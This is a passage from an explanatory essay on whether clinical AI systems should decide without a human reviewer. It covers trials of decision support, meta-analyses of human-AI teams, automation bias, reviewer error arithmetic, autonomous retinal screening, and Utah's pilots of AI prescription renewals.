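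If a ward program decided alone, the hospital could prove that the checker blocks drugs to which a patient has a recorded allergy, show that every update followed the authorised plan, and count the program's errors on last year's patients. But it could not give a justified figure for how often the program would misread a patient unlike any of those. The checker might not catch such a misreading, because it would be working from the same record.

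## What changes when no person reviews the decision?

A doctor who reviewed the ward program's decisions might catch a misreading that its checker had let through, but she might also approve it, or overrule the program when it was right. To find out whether reviewers help, researchers have to compare a person deciding alone, a person deciding with a system's advice, and the system deciding alone.

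### What each kind of study can show

Many trials of decision support compare only people who get advice with people who don't. Suppose doctors choose the right treatment for 80% of patients on their own and for 88% with a program's advice. Such a trial would correctly show that the advice helps. But if the program alone would have been right for 92%, the doctors' involvement lowered accuracy, and the trial could not show this because it never tested the program alone.

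| Study design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone against person with advice | Whether advice improves decisions | Whether the person improves on the system |
| Person alone against system alone | Which is right more often on the same cases | How well they would do together |
| Person with advice against system alone | Whether a reviewer helps or hinders | Whether either is safe enough |
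| Reviewers rate the system's decisions | How often they agree with it | Who is right |
| Patients randomly assigned to an arrangement | What the whole arrangement does for patients | Rare failures, unless the trial is huge |

In studies on written cases, even a system that decides "alone" has a human analyst, namely the researcher who wrote the case.

### The PROforma trials

The 16 trials that Fox counted in favour of PROforma systems are mainly evidence about systems that give advice. According to Fox's earlier overview, medical uses of the PROforma language include prescribing, genetic risk, reading X-ray images, childhood leukaemia and breast cancer. At least one of the studies, on family histories of breast and ovarian cancer, used simulated cases.

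The breast cancer system supported hospital teams of different specialists who meet to plan each patient's care. It gave recommendations on diagnosis, scans, treatment and whether the patient could join a clinical trial, with the arguments for and against them. Fox reports that in a 2012 study by Patkar and colleagues, the system's recommendations followed best practice significantly more often than the team's own decisions did.

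That result is useful because busy teams do overlook things. But measuring agreement with guidelines favors a system written to follow them. If a team spares a frail patient chemotherapy that the guideline recommends, such a measure can count a sensible exception as an error. The study also doesn't show whether patients lived longer.

Fox wrote that every trial up to that point had found a benefit. This record is encouraging, but some unsuccessful trials may have gone unpublished.

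None of this work tested what happens when no person reviews the decision. Pathfinder, Fox's COVID-19 program, could technically commit to decisions, but its developers set it to recommend. Fox reports that a commercial partner put a related program for assessing COVID-19 patients into routine use in a Liverpool hospital's emergency department, but he gives no results.

### When people and AI work together

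The broadest evidence on reviewers comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewing doctor would.

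Each result is an effect size, the difference in average performance divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Performance of the combination | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Against people alone | +0.64 |
| Against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks of creating something | +0.19, which could be chance |
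| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

People usually decided better with the AI than alone, but the combination was often no better than the AI alone. One experiment in the collection used the same design for different tasks, and adding a person lowered the AI's accuracy in one and raised it in another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. The pooled results are consistent with this but don't prove it.

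Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 preprint by the same three researchers, pooled 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People working with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53, but did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes could be used for the second comparison, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

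The 2024 analysis found that explaining the AI's output made no significant difference, while the 2026 analysis found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The FDA's guidance depends partly on whether a professional can review the basis of a recommendation, so it would matter a good deal which finding holds in hospitals.

Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising than having a person check all of it. By 2024, only three experiments had assigned separate parts of a task to each in advance, too few to support a conclusion. By 2026, there were enough for Vaccaro and colleagues to find that such divisions were associated with better results, though they warn that other features of those experiments may explain the difference. The Swedish mammography trial is a clinical example, in which a risk score determined how many radiologists read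 each image.

These averages need careful interpretation in safety-critical settings. Many participants were students or paid online workers, and a standard accuracy score gives a missed cancer the same weight as a missed bird. The comparison with "the better of the two" also depends on knowing which one performed better. Researchers can learn this from the experiment, but a hospital has to choose an arrangement beforehand.

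Two randomised trials by Ethan Goh and colleagues tested doctors on written cases with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. In the first, published in 2024, 50 doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with the model's help and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. In the second, published in 2025, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it, and roughly the same as GPT-4 alone. Doctors made better use of the model in the second trial, but they did not outperform the model alone in either one. The researchers had written the model's prompts, no real patients were involved, and the model is now several generations old.

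### Automation bias

One reason a reviewer may add little is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut down an engine did so. In interviews, they insisted that they would only have reduced its power to idle. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers used a device that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the device failed near the end, far fewer controllers noticed a conflict than when they had worked without it. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous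 car drive straight into an object.

Researchers have found automation bias in working professionals as well as students, but the size of the effect varies a lot between studies. Training can reduce it, though some training has reduced only errors of commission, not errors of omission. Adding a second person doesn't reliably help, since in one study teams were no better than individuals at noticing what the automation had missed.

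### How many errors must a reviewer catch?

Even without automation bias, a reviewer can do harm by overruling correct decisions. Suppose the ward program makes 1,000 treatment decisions, 50 of them wrong. A doctor who reviews them corrects 40% of the errors, which is 20, and wrongly reverses 1% of the 950 correct decisions, which is about 10. Errors fall from 50 to about 40.

Now suppose a better program gets only 10 decisions wrong. The same doctor corrects 4 of them and wrongly reverses about 10 of the other 990, so the errors rise from 10 to 16. In general, a reviewer reduces the number of errors only if

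share of errors corrected ÷ share of correct decisions reversed > number of correct decisions ÷ number of errors

The doctor's ratio is 40 in both cases, while the right-hand side is 19 for the weaker program and 99 for the better one. As a system improves, its reviewer has to become more discriminating to avoid making the decisions worse, but automation bias tends to make reviewers less discriminating.

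The severity of the errors also matters. If the 4 errors that the doctor corrects are missed infections, with a loss of 10 units each, and the 10 she introduces are needless courses of antibiotics, with a loss of 1 unit each, she prevents a loss of 40 units and causes a loss of 10. Her review is then worthwhile even though it increases the number of errors. This is the strongest argument for keeping a reviewer over a very accurate system, and it depends on her catching the dangerous errors in particular.

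There is little evidence on whether a human reviewer protects patients in rare cases. A reviewer who disagrees with 14 decisions in 1,000 could be catching nearly every serious error or none. A hospital could find out by planting known errors among the decisions and counting how many the reviewer stops. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures. Without such a test, any claim that the reviewer does or doesn't protect patients in these cases is an assumption.

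### Retinal screening without a doctor

IDx-DR, software that the FDA authorised in 2018, screens people with diabetes for retinal damage without a doctor having to read the photographs. These patients need regular screening because diabetes can damage the retina long before they notice any loss of sight. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software's result is either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in a year.

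Michael Abràmoff and colleagues ran the trial behind that authorisation, with 900 people at ten American primary care sites. The software detected 87.2% of the patients whom a specialist reading centre judged to have more than mild disease, and cleared 90.7% of those the centre judged not to have it. At those rates, if 100 of every 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would miss about 13 of them and refer about 84 people without it. The trial had no group screened by ordinary eye doctors, and it did not follow patients to see who kept their sight.

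Later results have varied between products and settings. In 2021 Aaron Lee and colleagues ran seven screening systems on images from nearly 24,000 US veterans, and the share of disease detected ranged from about 51% to 86%. Approval of one system is therefore poor evidence that another will perform well.

The strongest argument for letting such software decide alone comes from a 2024 trial in which Risa Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist. As with Garmin's Autoland, the benefit depends on what would have happened without the system, and most of these patients would not have been examined in that time. The trial supports the claim that requiring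 a doctor causes delay, although it measured completed examinations, not whether patients kept their sight.

Eye screening suits a system that decides alone. The software answers the same yes-or-no question for every patient, the disease usually progresses slowly, and a patient whose disease is missed should be screened again in a year. A specialist sees the patients the software refers, so only its negative decisions go unreviewed. However, if the software misreads a patient's unusual eye, it could make the same mistake every year.

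### Utah's prescription renewals

A broader test began in Utah around the start of 2026, when the state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. State and federal law do not ordinarily allow this, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The system may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed it. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A renewal goes through these steps:

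1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
3. It asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests that are due.
4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor.

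Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can question any renewal, each of which is marked as AI-generated. So even in the final phase, a pharmacist handles every prescription, but that pharmacist has not interviewed the patient and is as susceptible to automation bias as anyone else.

The company calls renewals low-risk, which is fair for most of the 192 drugs on the original list. But the list also included apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, which steadies the heartbeat but can dangerously disturb it in some patients. Renewing these drugs is routine only while the patient's condition stays the same, so the system has to detect when it changes.

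Doctors' oversight shrinks in three phases. They review every renewal before it goes out for the first 250 patients, and every decision afterwards for the next 1,000. After that they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a lighter second phase, in which the company would check a tenth of cases.)

Fierce Healthcare also reports the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctors thought 31% of the AI's referrals for clinical reasons were overly cautious.

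The 97% approval rate is generous. A second doctor looked only at renewals that the first had questioned, so this second opinion could only raise the rate. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. They judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a patient's black stools, a possible sign of bleeding, the doctor would see nothing wrong. The state's *Policy Memorandum* of May 2026 considered this weakness and examined whether to require access to the patient's existing health record.

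About three months into the program, the state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The disagreements between the AI and its supervising doctors carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, and the state had no robust evidence yet that the program benefits patients.

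All of these results come from the first phase, when a doctor authorised every request, so they do not show how patients fare without a reviewer. The samples are also small. If 250 patients pass through without a serious error, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1.2%.

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's suspension and complained that it had learned of the agreement late. The American College of Physicians (2026) asked for doctors' oversight to continue. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Utah kept the program and removed two drugs from the list.

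In October 2026 Utah went further and let Nolla Health use AI to write first prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels, with doctors checking the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance. In another new pilot, a system from a second company, August AI, renews prescriptions and screens patients for suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Acne creams are a sensible place to start, since the likely side effects are redness and peeling. But a safe record with creams would be weak evidence for letting the software prescribe anything stronger.

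### Who answers for a mistake?

Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility. Under the Utah agreement, harmed patients can still sue Doctronic, which has bought malpractice insurance for its system. But the state will not take licensing action against a doctor whose only role in a renewal was being named as the prescriber. Nolla's prescriptions will also carry a clinician's name, although no clinician writes them.

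Sparing those doctors is fair because they made no decision. But a patient who reads the name on the label may believe that a doctor considered the case. If the aim is to hold somebody accountable for the decision, naming the company would be more honest.

It can be worse to have a person approve decisions without enough time to review them. In a 2019 paper, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A doctor who has ten seconds to approve each of 400 decisions is in that position. The hospital can say that a doctor approved everything, but the patients are hardly any safer. The operator in Uber's test car is a less clear example because, although the software gave her almost no warning, she was also looking at her phone.

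Elish's idea describes a pattern and doesn't measure how common it is. One study found that making people accountable for their accuracy reduced automation bias, which is some evidence in favour of holding reviewers responsible. This probably works only if reviewers also have the time and information to check. Without either, being held responsible can make them more anxious without making them much more accurate.

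### One mistake, thousands of patients

If one doctor in a hundred overlooks failing kidneys when renewing a certain drug, the other ninety-nine will still notice them, but a program with that fault will overlook them in every patient until somebody finds the fault. The average error rate may be the same, but the program's errors harm many patients of the same kind at once.

Repetition also has an advantage. A hundred identical errors form a pattern that someone can find and correct with one change to the software, whereas retraining a hundred doctors would take much longer. Finding the pattern is harder than correcting it, because a doctor who reviews one renewal at a time may see the fault only once and take it for a fluke.

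Monthly samples can also easily miss dangerous errors. Suppose a system handles 10,000 renewals a month and makes a particular dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000, affecting about 10 patients. A reviewer who checks 5% of the renewals has only a 39% chance of seeing any of those errors that month. Checking 10% raises the chance to 63%, and either way the reviewer still has to recognise the error.

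This calculation is simple probability, not evidence from a deployed system, and Utah has not yet published data that would test it. A better sample would include more renewals of dangerous drugs and more patients whose condition has changed, since checking renewals of vitamin tablets is unlikely to prevent a death. The state could also compare hospital admissions among patients whose prescriptions the AI renewed with admissions among similar patients whose doctors renewed them. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any harm it becomes aware of, but a patient who bleeds after a wrongly renewed prescription will probably go to an emergency department, where the staff may not know that an AI renewed it.
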